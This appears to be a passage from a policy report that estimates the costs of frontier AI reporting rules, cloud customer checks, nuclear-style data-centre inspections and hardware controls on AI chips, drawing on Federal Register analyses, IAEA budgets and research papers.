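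BIS's proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), estimates that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimates their combined reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), a submission from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, asked BIS to add a chip registry that would track large concentrations of hardware.

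### From hours to dollars

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a US agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it can require companies to supply information, and it must estimate how long they will spend supplying it. BIS estimated 5,000 hours but did not convert that time into dollars. The cloud rule, published eight months earlier, gives hourly rates of $118 for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer. Each rate is twice the average wage for that occupation, to allow for benefits and overheads.

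If 15 companies shared the work equally and lawyers did all of it, the cost per company would be

5,000 hours ÷ 15 companies × $157 an hour ≈ $52,000 a year.

California and New York apply their strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, $52,000 is about 0.01% of revenue, or a little under an hour's sales. The lawyer's rate may be too low, since security specialists and AI researchers would have to answer some of the questions. At $500 an hour, the total would be $167,000, or about 0.03% of revenue. Both totals are rough calculations based on an official estimate of hours, not on what any company spent.

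BIS did not explain how it arrived at 5,000 hours. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours a year each, or 83 a quarter. That may be enough for a company that can copy most of its answers from existing reports, but it looks low for one whose lawyers check every sentence. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, reporting would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue about 0.1% of that revenue. If 100 companies each spent 333 hours a year, the industry would pay about $5 million a year.

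BIS's estimate also leaves out the risk of a leak. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. A file describing how every leading developer protects its weights would be valuable to a spy, and one serious breach could cost more than decades of paperwork.

### Identifying the customers of cloud companies

A developer can rent a cluster instead of owning one. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers of rented computing verify the identity of every foreign customer, and make sure that their foreign resellers did too. Providers would record each customer's name, address, payment method and IP addresses. They would also tell the department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

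The department's analysis in the Federal Register (2024) shows in detail how officials build such an estimate. It divides the work into seven tasks and prices each with the same kind of multiplication:

cost = firms × share of firms that do the task × times a year × hours each time × hourly rate

The low estimate for checking new customers assumes that 80% of 25 providers need to do the work, and that each of those has 100 new accounts a year, which take 20 minutes apiece. At $118 an hour, that comes to about $78,000. The high estimate assumes 1,837 firms with 1,000 new accounts each and comes to $71.5 million. For tasks that a firm does only once, such as learning the rules, the department spreads the cost over ten years in equal annual amounts that include interest. The figures below use its 7% rate.

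| Task | Low estimate, per year | High estimate, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Designing an identification programme | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking new customers | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the programme | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Yearly certification | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Teaching foreign resellers the rules | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
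| Handling reports on resellers and AI training | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
| **Total** | **$276,633** | **$171,710,283** |

At a 3% interest rate, the low total falls to $270,672, the bottom of the department's quoted range. The top of the range is more than 600 times higher, mostly because it assumes 1,837 firms. The department got that number by adding all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers to its core group of 25 providers, though it said most of the resellers probably don't resell cloud computing at all. On the department's assumptions, a firm that carried out all seven tasks would pay between about $18,000 and $97,000 a year. If only the 25 core providers had to comply, the total would be about $2.4 million a year even at the higher figure (a rough calculation from the department's tables).

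The estimate could also be too low. A thousand new foreign accounts a year seems very few for one of the four companies that dominate the market. If a provider opened a hypothetical million accounts a year, it would spend $39 million on checks at the department's rate of $39 each. It would surely automate the work, as banks do, but then the main cost would be software and disputed cases, which the tables omit.

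The department appears to have made an arithmetical mistake in estimating its own costs. It expects 500 notifications a year, each taking two officials ten hours at $102.30 an hour, and gives the total as $409,200, but those inputs multiply to $1,023,000. Either sum is small for a federal department, but the error suggests that nobody checked this part of the estimate very closely.

The objections were mostly about value for money and the effect on customers. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the government had published too little evidence about the threat for anyone to tell whether the cost was justified. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, warned of harm to a wide range of businesses and to users around the world who value privacy. If those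 users moved to foreign providers, the loss would be a second-order cost that none of the department's seven tasks covers. Losing even a few big customers could easily cost a large cloud company more than $97,000 a year.

### What became of the two rules

Both proposals relied at least partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). That order had called for the BIS rule and was the basis for the reports on AI training in the cloud rule (Federal Register, 2024). The cloud rule's identity checks rest on a January 2021 order, which a March 2026 notice still lists among the measures against foreign cyberattacks (Federal Register, 2026). In February 2026, however, an automated tracker showed no final version of the cloud rule.

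A later administration could revive the BIS rule fairly easily. BIS based its power to demand the information on the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's readiness to support national defence, and a new president could order the same reports as long as Congress keeps that law in force. BIS also has some experience, having sent AI developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. The legal part of a national register might therefore take months rather than years, though BIS would still need staff to review the reports.

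### The laws in force and about to take effect

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American thresholds, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission could learn of a training run before it finishes. The Commission's 2021 cost assessment for the act doesn't cover the duties for general-purpose models, because the original proposal it accompanied had no separate duties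 for them.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. They must also protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York first passed a rather different law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an amending bill from January 2026 that largely copied California's approach. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and model reports. One set of documents should therefore satisfy both states.

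The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers have to register by the same date. The state's registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The amending bill's text, which the New York State Senate publishes, specifies what each company must file:

- A disclosure statement, renewed every two years or when the details change, with the company's addresses, its main owners and three named contacts.
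- A summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its own models.
- A report on any critical safety incident within 72 hours, with a separate warning to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A single fine could exceed many years of paperwork costs, so developers have a strong financial reason to file.

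Most of this adds little work for the largest developers, which already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, according to the bill. A company can also comply by putting the required information in a system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a new model, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If a developer with $500 million in revenue spent ten times as long on these filings as BIS expected it to spend on federal ones, it would pay around $520,000 a year, or 0.1% of revenue. This estimate is rough, and the multiple of ten was chosen to be generous. The number of companies covered is also uncertain, because the laws set thresholds and don't name companies. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* mentions OpenAI and Anthropic as two that must register. Including large technology groups that train their own models, the total is probably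 between five and twenty.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the beginning of 2027, with similar requirements, and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. The audits will probably cost more than the other filings, because a developer has to pay outsiders to check whether it follows its framework. If five auditors each worked 500 hours at the lawyer's rate of $157, the fee would be about $390,000. A more thorough audit by scarce specialists might cost several million dollars, which a developer with $500 million in revenue would notice but one with tens of billions would not.

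Differences between states also add some cost, though less than one would expect from the number of laws. An incident procedure that meets New York's 72-hour limit will also meet California's 15-day limit. New York can also accept reports that a developer files under an equivalent federal rule, if one ever exists. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, so that they would not have to build a new one.

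The state laws don't collect important information that a halt would require. A New York official will know which companies are large frontier developers and whom to call, but the companies don't have to disclose where their clusters are or what they plan to train next. They must publish a model report only when they release a model, after the training run is over. The EU requires earlier notification, but only about the model, and doesn't create a register of clusters through it. The proposed BIS rule would have provided both the clusters' locations and advance notice of training.

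### Who reads the filings, and who pays them

Reading the companies' reports may cost more than writing them. New York has given this job to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The amending bill charges large developers proportionate shares of the office's full operating costs. If DIGIT had 20 staff who each cost $240,000 a year, the figure CBO used for BIS, and ten developers split the cost equally, each would pay $480,000 a year. The staff and developer numbers are invented, but with these numbers a developer would pay several times more to have its reports read than the $52,000 estimated for the federal reports.

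A new research centre at Binghamton University, funded by $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced models and work with DIGIT on the companies' frameworks, The Paypers reports. The state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Taxpayers mostly fund the best-known national and European AI offices. Figures from the offices' early years show their rough scale but are too old to use as current budgets. The European Commission planned more than 140 staff for its AI Office in 2024. Britain put an initial £100 million in 2023 into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, and in 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for what is now the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Only the EU office was set up to enforce reporting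 duties. The British and American bodies have mainly tested models by agreement with the developers, so much of their money has gone to technical staff who could judge whether a filing was true. A register needs such staff as well as clerks if the government wants to check what companies report.

### Whether the rules weigh most on small firms

The cloud rule's fixed costs would weigh most on small firms. A reseller with $2 million in yearly revenue would spend about 0.9% of it on compliance at the Commerce Department's lowest cost per firm, and nearly 5% at the highest. The same tasks would take a negligible share of a giant cloud company's revenue. The department considered exempting small providers but decided against it, because attackers could rent from them instead. However, a reseller could adopt its supplier's identification programme, and a provider with strong security practices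 could apply for an exemption.

The objection is much weaker for the rules on frontier developers. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s takes about 70 million chip-hours if the chips run at 40% of their peak. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, a single run would cost roughly $140 million, so a company that can pay for one can also afford $52,000 of paperwork. New York also exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from registration, quarterly summaries and the charge for DIGIT, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. These developers must still publish a basic report on each new model and report critical incidents. A start-up that only adapts someone else's large model appears to escape even those duties, because the act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use.

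These protections will weaken as chips improve. If the price of a given amount of computing halved every two years, the same 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $4 million after ten years, and many more companies would exceed the threshold. Governments could raise the threshold to exempt them, as BIS expected to do with its own. But algorithms keep improving too, so a higher threshold could leave a growing number of risky training runs off the register.

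The revenue test has a more immediate flaw. A new laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before selling anything. It could easily pay for the paperwork, but with no revenue and no large affiliate, it would not have to register in New York.

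## Inspecting data centres on the model of nuclear safeguards

Registers depend on companies telling the truth, and a developer that meant to defy a halt would have a strong incentive to leave a cluster out, so inspectors would need to visit data centres. Governments have inspected nuclear plants for more than half a century through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has 180 member states. Its safeguards, which use accounting, inspection and surveillance to check that nobody diverts nuclear material into weapons, cost about €171 million a year. A similar sum might pay for regular visits to the world's largest AI data centres, but the cost would be many times higher if inspectors also had to monitor thousands of small ones.

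### What nuclear inspectors do

The most detailed comparison with AI comes from Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a Stanford paper written mostly under contract to OpenAI's policy research team. At declared sites, meaning those a state has told the agency about, the routine runs like this:

1. The state lists every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from uranium mines, mills and some waste sites.
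2. Each operator keeps accounts of its material, and the state reports them to the agency.
3. Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. The interval is meant to be short enough for them to notice a diversion before anyone could finish a weapon. They also make some visits at random times.
4. On site they count containers, weigh them, measure radiation and take samples. They make quick, rough measurements of many containers and careful ones of a random few. Cameras and tamper-evident seals cover the time between visits.
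5. If the figures don't match, the agency asks the state to explain, measures again or requests wider access. It can take a serious case to the UN Security Council.

For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of catching a diversion.

Baker's version for AI replaces the containers with chips. An inspector would pick serial numbers at random from a data centre's declared list. The operator would have to show the inspector those chips, and the inspector would check that they were the right ones and that nobody had tampered with them. Other inspectors would watch the factories that make advanced chips. Because there are few such factories, watching them should cost little compared with visiting data centres.

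Routine inspections of declared sites do not find secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb around 1990, working partly in buildings next to those that inspectors were visiting. Many states have since signed Additional Protocols, agreements that let inspectors into more places, and Baker knows of no major failure where these apply. But the International Atomic Energy Agency still learns of suspicious sites mainly from national intelligence services. Its budget excludes the cost of their satellites and spies, so it understates the full cost of nuclear verification. The budget of an AI inspectorate that relied on tips about hidden data centres would also understate the full cost of its work.

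### What the agency spends

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification (roughly $200 million at an assumed $1.17 to the euro), or 39% of the agency's regular operating budget. Baker's figure for 2022 was about $150 million, though exchange rates may explain part of the difference.

About €69 million of the total goes to the three divisions that carry out safeguards in particular countries. Another €70 million pays for instruments, laboratories, computer systems and the analysis of information. This support costs about as much as the divisions that send out inspectors, so a budget for data-centre inspectors that covered only salaries and flights would probably be far too low.

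The number of IAEA inspections has barely changed for years. The agency made 3,011 field verifications in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, and 2,900 in each of the next two years. It counted more than 3,000 in 2024, at over 1,300 sites. The 2025 totals were nearly 3,000 verifications and more than 1,400 sites, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, which cites the agency's annual statement.

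Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in a comment for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, put the number of nuclear safeguards inspectors at about 800. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent just over 14,000 calendar days at sites in 2023. That is only about 18 days per inspector, so the 800 probably include many who work mainly at headquarters.

Dividing the budget by these counts gives about €57,000 (or $67,000) per inspection and €12,000 per day on site. Both figures are rough and include the cost of laboratories and head office. The cost per inspection is more than three times the $20,000 assumed earlier for a visit to check exported chips. Data-centre inspectors wouldn't need a laboratory to analyse uranium, but they would need a way to tell genuine chips from fake or altered ones.

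Two other treaty bodies have smaller budgets. In the mid-2020s, the organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which runs a worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations, has had roughly $130 million a year, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has had roughly €80 million. The chemical-weapons body may be the closer parallel to data-centre inspection in one respect, because it inspects commercial plants whose owners have trade secrets to protect. All three budgets are in the tens to hundreds of millions a year, which is about what governments have been willing to pay for a standing inspectorate.

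The IAEA's 2026–2027 programme also pays for the agency to stay ready to return to North Korea, where it has had no inspectors since 2009.

### Baker's three comparisons

Baker asks whether inspecting AI chips would cost more than states already accept for nuclear material. He compares the two on three measures and treats the costs as roughly similar if the AI figure is less than ten times the nuclear one. This definition is generous, since a tenfold increase in the IAEA's verification budget would bring it to about $2 billion.

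| Measure | Nuclear safeguards | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | 2,900 (measured, 2019 and 2020) | 100–1,000 large data centres to visit (estimates from 2023 or earlier) |
| Items examined a year | About 165,000 (25,000 seals measured, the rest a rough calculation) | 58,000–580,000 (rough calculation) |
| Share of world output lost to interruptions | 0.002% (rough calculation) | 0.006% (rough calculation) |

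Inspectors could visit each of 1,000 data centres nearly three times a year without making more visits in total than the IAEA does. Baker expected far fewer data centres than that to hold the most advanced chips.

For the second, he adds to the 25,000 seals an estimate of the items inspectors count each year. He assumes they take inventory at 80% of 700 facilities and examine 250 items at each, which makes 140,000 items. His range for AI assumes that the world has 2.5 billion chips, a number he deliberately set far above how many exist, and that a violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year.

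The third measure covers a cost that falls on operators, since stocktaking can mean shutting part of a plant down. At a large nuclear facility it can occupy up to ten inspectors for one to two weeks. Nuclear energy accounts for about 0.4% of world output, and Baker assumes that the average facility loses two days' production a year:

0.4% × 2 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.002%

For AI he assumes that inspectors examine 0.023% of all chips each year, and that each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day:

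0.023% × 100 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.006%

Baker estimates the cost as a share of the AI chips' output. He converts this to a share of world output by assuming that AI chips produce everything the world makes, so the true loss would be much smaller. He also assumes that inspectors can check chip factories without stopping production. If they can't, the cost could be considerably higher. Baker calls his estimates extremely rough.

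### How many chips an inspector has to examine

The 0.023% comes from a formula that Baker adapted from work by Yonadav Shavit, another researcher on verifying AI agreements:

n = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

- n is the number of chips that inspectors must examine in a year.
- F is the number of rounds of inspection a year.
- p is the chance of catching a violation in a given round.
- M is the number of chips that a violation needs.
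- N is the total number of chips from which inspectors draw their sample.

Suppose someone has secretly moved M of the N chips out of the declared data centres. An inspector who picks a serial number at random has an M/N chance of picking a missing chip, so the chance of picking none in k tries is (1 − M/N)ᵏ. Setting that equal to 1 − p, where p is the required chance of detection, and solving for k gives the number of checks in one round. Multiplying by F, the number of rounds per year, gives the total for the year. The formula assumes that an inspector might pick the same chip twice, which makes the answer slightly too high.

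If there are 20 million chips and one round of inspections a year, inspectors have to examine about 4,600 chips in each round to have a 90% chance of detecting a violation that needs 10,000 chips, or 0.05% of the total. If a violation needs only 1,000 chips, they have to examine about 46,000.

These two sizes roughly match thresholds that regulators have already used. Ten thousand H100s running for a year at 40% of their peak perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly above the reporting threshold in the proposed American rule. One thousand perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵, slightly above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. On these assumptions, policing the EU threshold by random inspection would take ten times as many examinations as the American one.

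The 20 million is an assumption, because nobody keeps a complete register of installed AI chips. Spending suggests that the real number is rising fast. If half of the four largest cloud companies' planned capital spending for 2026 went on chips at $37,500 each, they would add nearly ten million in a single year. The sample grows in proportion:

| Chips in the world (N) | Examined if a violation needs 10,000 | Examined if it needs 1,000 |
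|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2,300 | 23,000 |
| 20 million | 4,600 | 46,000 |
| 40 million | 9,200 | 92,000 |
| 2.5 billion (Baker's ceiling) | 580,000 | 5.8 million |

Inspectors would still need to make about 4,600 examinations a year if a cheat worked faster, although they would have to travel much more. A cheat using 120,000 chips instead of 10,000 could finish the same forbidden training run in one month instead of twelve, so inspectors would need a round every month. But twelve times as many chips would be missing, so each round could be a twelfth of the size.

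The formula also gives the cost of the interruptions. If examining one chip idles 100 for a day, 4,600 examinations waste about 11 million chip-hours, worth $22 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. With 46,000 examinations the loss is about $220 million, more than the IAEA spends on all its verification. The figure of 100 is a guess, somewhat more than the 72 chips in a rack that Nvidia now sells. Inspectors could avoid much of the loss by coming during maintenance, but operators would then know when to expect them.

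Better algorithms also raise inspection costs, because a violator then needs fewer chips. If they halved the computing needed for a given model every year (a rate chosen for illustration), work that now takes 10,000 chips would take only 1,250 after three years, and the yearly sample would grow from 4,600 to about 37,000. Faster chips have the same effect. A treaty could keep its threshold and inspection costs steady, but it would then allow more capable models every year.

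Random sampling from a declared list of chips cannot detect chips that were never on it. It also fails if an operator can return a missing chip before the inspector arrives, or forge its serial number. Baker therefore proposes short-notice inspections, cameras, and a minimum time that a data centre must hold a chip before shipping it on.

### What many small sites would cost

Visiting data centres may well cost more than examining the chips in them. An inspector already at a data centre can check another 20 chips for little extra money, but each additional data centre requires another journey, with its own escorts and clearances.

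*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from MIRI, explains why inspectors might have many sites to monitor. While large training runs are allowed, developers will probably do them in a few large data centres, because that is easier. An agreement forbidding them would give anyone who wants to cheat a reason to spread the work across several sites. Sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, so a halt might add to inspectors' work by requiring them to monitor fairly small data centres too.

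The costs in the table below are rough calculations that assume 20 million chips are spread evenly over sites of different sizes and that each inspection costs $67,000, the IAEA's average.

| Chips at each site | Number of sites | One visit a year | One visit a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200 | $13 million | $160 million |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | $67 million | $800 million |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | $270 million | $3.2 billion |
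| 1,000 | 20,000 | $1.3 billion | $16 billion |

Monthly visits to 200 giant sites would cost less than the IAEA's verification work. Monthly visits to every site with 5,000 chips would cost 16 times as much as that work, which is more than any treaty body's budget has ever been. That would still be only about 0.4% of what the four largest cloud companies plan to invest in 2026.

Inspectors could save money by checking a random sample of chips instead of visiting every site. If the chips were spread over 20,000 sites, a sample of 4,600 would require visits to about 4,100 sites and cost roughly $275 million a year. If a violation needs only 1,000 chips, inspectors would need a larger sample, which would take them to about 18,000 sites and cost around $1.2 billion, eliminating most of the saving. Remote location checks could also replace many of the visits.

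Inspections would also cost less if small sites could not be used for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, might have fast links inside it but only a slow one to the outside, enough to answer users' questions but too slow for large-scale training. Inspectors would then mainly have to check that nobody had changed the wiring. But any limit on linking chips, including this one, would already be a partial halt.

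Baker advises starting with a small system whose legal powers can grow. The IAEA's safeguards started with research reactors and took years to reach every declared nuclear facility. Improvements that member states could adopt by majority vote came fairly quickly, while those that each national legislature had to ratify took years longer and still don't apply everywhere. A first AI inspectorate might therefore visit only the 200 or so largest sites, provided its founding treaty let it add smaller ones without new ratification. Such an inspectorate would cost between $13 million and $160 million a year, by the figures above.

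### Secrets and the purpose of a computation

Companies and armed forces would object to outside inspectors entering their data centres. Baker replies that states have accepted more intrusive measures. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were and let each other's inspectors in. Under the later New START treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Operators of nuclear plants let inspectors near the centrifuges, but escort them and check the equipment they bring.

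But the US and Russia agreed on and carried out those missile inspections themselves, outside the IAEA's budget. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the US and China, voluntarily place only selected facilities under the agency's safeguards. Most of the agency's work is in countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would matter most in the US and China, and it would have to deal with their military data centres, which would otherwise be an obvious place to hide a training run. The €171 million therefore pays for very little of the kind of inspection that would be hardest to arrange for AI.

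Even if the host cooperated, inspectors would have to tell forbidden computations from permitted ones. A nuclear inspector can learn most of what matters by measuring the material, but a data-centre inspector would need access to records, code or signals that may reveal a company's most valuable work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, describes six layers of checks on how chips are used. One relies on security features inside the chips, which might replace some inspectors. Two would add equipment on site, with devices to record the data passing between chips and sensors to measure things like power use. The last three depend on people, through whistleblower protection, staff interviews and national intelligence.

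Whistleblower schemes and interviews need little preparation and would probably be the cheapest to start, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The monitoring equipment still needs years of development. To analyse its records, a verifier would repeat part of a declared computation and check whether the results matched, using small clusters of computers that both sides trusted. Scher and Thiergart call such shared trust "a tall order".

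This equipment would make the total cost depend even more on the number of sites, because each site would need its own. If fitting out a site cost $1 million (an invented figure), 200 sites would cost $200 million and 4,000 would cost $4 billion, excluding maintenance. Secrecy would add to the price, because both sides would want to take the devices apart to check for hidden transmitters.

### How the 2023 assumptions have held up

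Baker's ceiling of 2.5 billion chips still seems unlikely to be exceeded. He assumed a price of $1,000 each, but at $37,500 they would cost about $94 trillion, close to the world's yearly output. The number in use could grow a hundredfold from 20 million and still be below his ceiling.

The burden of inspection on the economy would grow for some time. At present numbers, chips can multiply while world output grows by a few per cent a year, and the examinations needed would rise with the chips. Baker argued that the burden would not grow, because the number of chips could not keep doubling unless world output grew too. That limit may apply near 2.5 billion chips, which even at $1,000 each would cost as much as the world spends on research and development.

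Baker's assumption that a violation would use at least 10,000 chips for a year has become more doubtful. He noted that Google had trained its PaLM model on about 6,000 chips over two months. Frontier developers now use far more, but a halt might have to cover models well behind the frontier, which need less computing power as chips and algorithms improve. The "six layers" paper covers only violations that use thousands of chips for several months. Detecting smaller ones would require the larger samples in the right-hand column of the table.

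The estimate of 100 to 1,000 large data centres was already uncertain in 2023, when one analyst said the number had doubled in five years, or grown by about 15% a year. If that growth continued, the inspectorate's budget would have to grow as fast, or its inspectors would visit each site half as often after five years. The number of places where the IAEA works has grown much more slowly, from 1,314 in 2018 to a little over 1,400 in 2025.

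Baker's optimism also depended on finding a way to check what chips do that protected secrets at an acceptable cost. Two years later, the "six layers" paper still listed most of the technology as unfinished. Baker's calculation covers the cost of inspections to confirm that the devices were present and intact, but not the cost of the devices themselves.

The IAEA's finances are another reason not to treat its budget as a stable guide. Member states froze the budget in cash terms for 2026, a cut of 3.8% after inflation. The G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, objected in May that the draft for 2027 would repeat the cut. Many members also pay late. €124.2 million of the contributions due for 2025 was still unpaid when the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* called the increase in arrears unprecedented.

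By June 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half its members had not paid, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). Carlson and Tilemann report that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that month that without significant payments soon, the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations. The United States and China, which together owe 45% of the budget, have both increasingly failed to pay on time.

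An AI inspectorate funded in the same way would depend on the same two governments, whose companies it would be inspecting. Its budget might equal what the four largest cloud companies invest in two and a half hours, yet it could still run out of money if one treasury delayed a payment. Charging data-centre operators directly, as New York does with its frontier developers, would be more dependable and would put the cost on the firms whose chips made the inspections necessary. However, companies that pay for their inspectors usually want a say in how many there are.

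## Controls built into AI chips

Inspectors can count chips, but they can't stop them unless the operator cooperates or someone cuts the power. A hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature in or attached to a chip that reports or limits how the chip is used, could do some of this without a visit. Designing such controls might cost $10–100 million, which is very little for this industry. Fitting them to millions of chips could cost billions, and even a small loss of speed could also cost billions. Most of the controls that would matter in a halt have no working prototype.

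*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product, and engineers could build "near-term" ones without fundamental research. Mechanisms rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

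### Metering

A meter counts the operations a chip performs, so a regulator can check whether a training run exceeds a limit. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Reusing them would be cheapest, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. Another design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance, reduces it as the chip works, and shuts down part of the chip's logic when the allowance runs out.

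A large training run passes data among thousands of chips, so adding up their totals can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

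Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, avoid this by having each chip keep a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. The chip sends this log along with its results, and the receiving chip updates each entry by the rule

c(s) ← max(c(s), c′(s))

where c(s) is the count it already holds for source s, and c′(s) is the count that has just arrived. The total for the run is the sum of all the entries. In the example, A ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. A log covering a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small beside the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange.

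A developer could try to get around the limit by stopping a training run just below it and feeding the partly trained model into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore delay the use of outside data unless an auditor had vouched for it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷. Honest developers would also face delays or auditors' fees.

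### Operating licences

The offline licences described earlier could run for a fixed time instead of a fixed number of operations. Renewal could work like this:

1. The chip produces a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old licence.
2. The licensing authority signs a message containing that number and a new allowance.
3. The chip checks the signature against a key that its maker built in, and adds the allowance.
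4. If the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down. In a scheme from researchers at RAND, it falls to 1% of its normal performance.

To order a halt, the authority would stop issuing licences. Disconnecting a data centre from the internet wouldn't help its owner, because the chips would stop working without new licences. The halt would take effect only as existing licences ran out. If licences lasted 90 days and renewal dates were spread evenly, half the chips would still be running 45 days after the order. A cluster of 100,000 H100s with fresh licences could complete about three training runs of 10²⁶ operations before the licences expired, at the rate of one a month calculated earlier for the proposed US reporting rule.

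Daily licences would nearly eliminate the delay, but a fault at the licensing authority could then stop every licensed chip within a day. Frequent renewal also burdens operators who keep their machines offline for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences to these sites over one-way links, which let data in but not out.

The number of governments that must sign each licence matters as much as how long the licence lasts. If five governments hold keys and any three can renew, the chips stop only if at least three refuse. If all five must sign, any one of them can halt everyone's chips by not signing.

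### Limits on links between chips

Frontier training needs fast connections because the chips constantly share their results. An H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours. One proposal, from a BIS request for comment, would limit traffic outside an authorised group of chips to less than one gigabyte a second, roughly a thousandth of the H100's rate. This would have a similar effect to Scher and Thiergart's 128-chip groups.

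A permanent cap like this would already be a partial halt. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible approach, in which each chip would encrypt its output so that only approved chips could read it. Regulators could use the approvals to check how large a cluster was, and limit its size only if the danger justified it. This suits a system that is meant to stay unused better than a fixed cap does.

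Any limit on links will become less effective as developers learn to train over slow connections. Ansari cites companies that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. One such project synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. These models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the method would work for the largest ones. Ansari also found no analysis of what speed limit would block frontier training without disrupting other scientific computing.

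### The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops the sealed supervising processor mentioned earlier into a system called FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the work. A "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-protected "secure enclosure" would check the chip's work against rules such as a cap on operations, a list of approved neighbouring chips or a licence requirement. The parties to an agreement could change these rules later.

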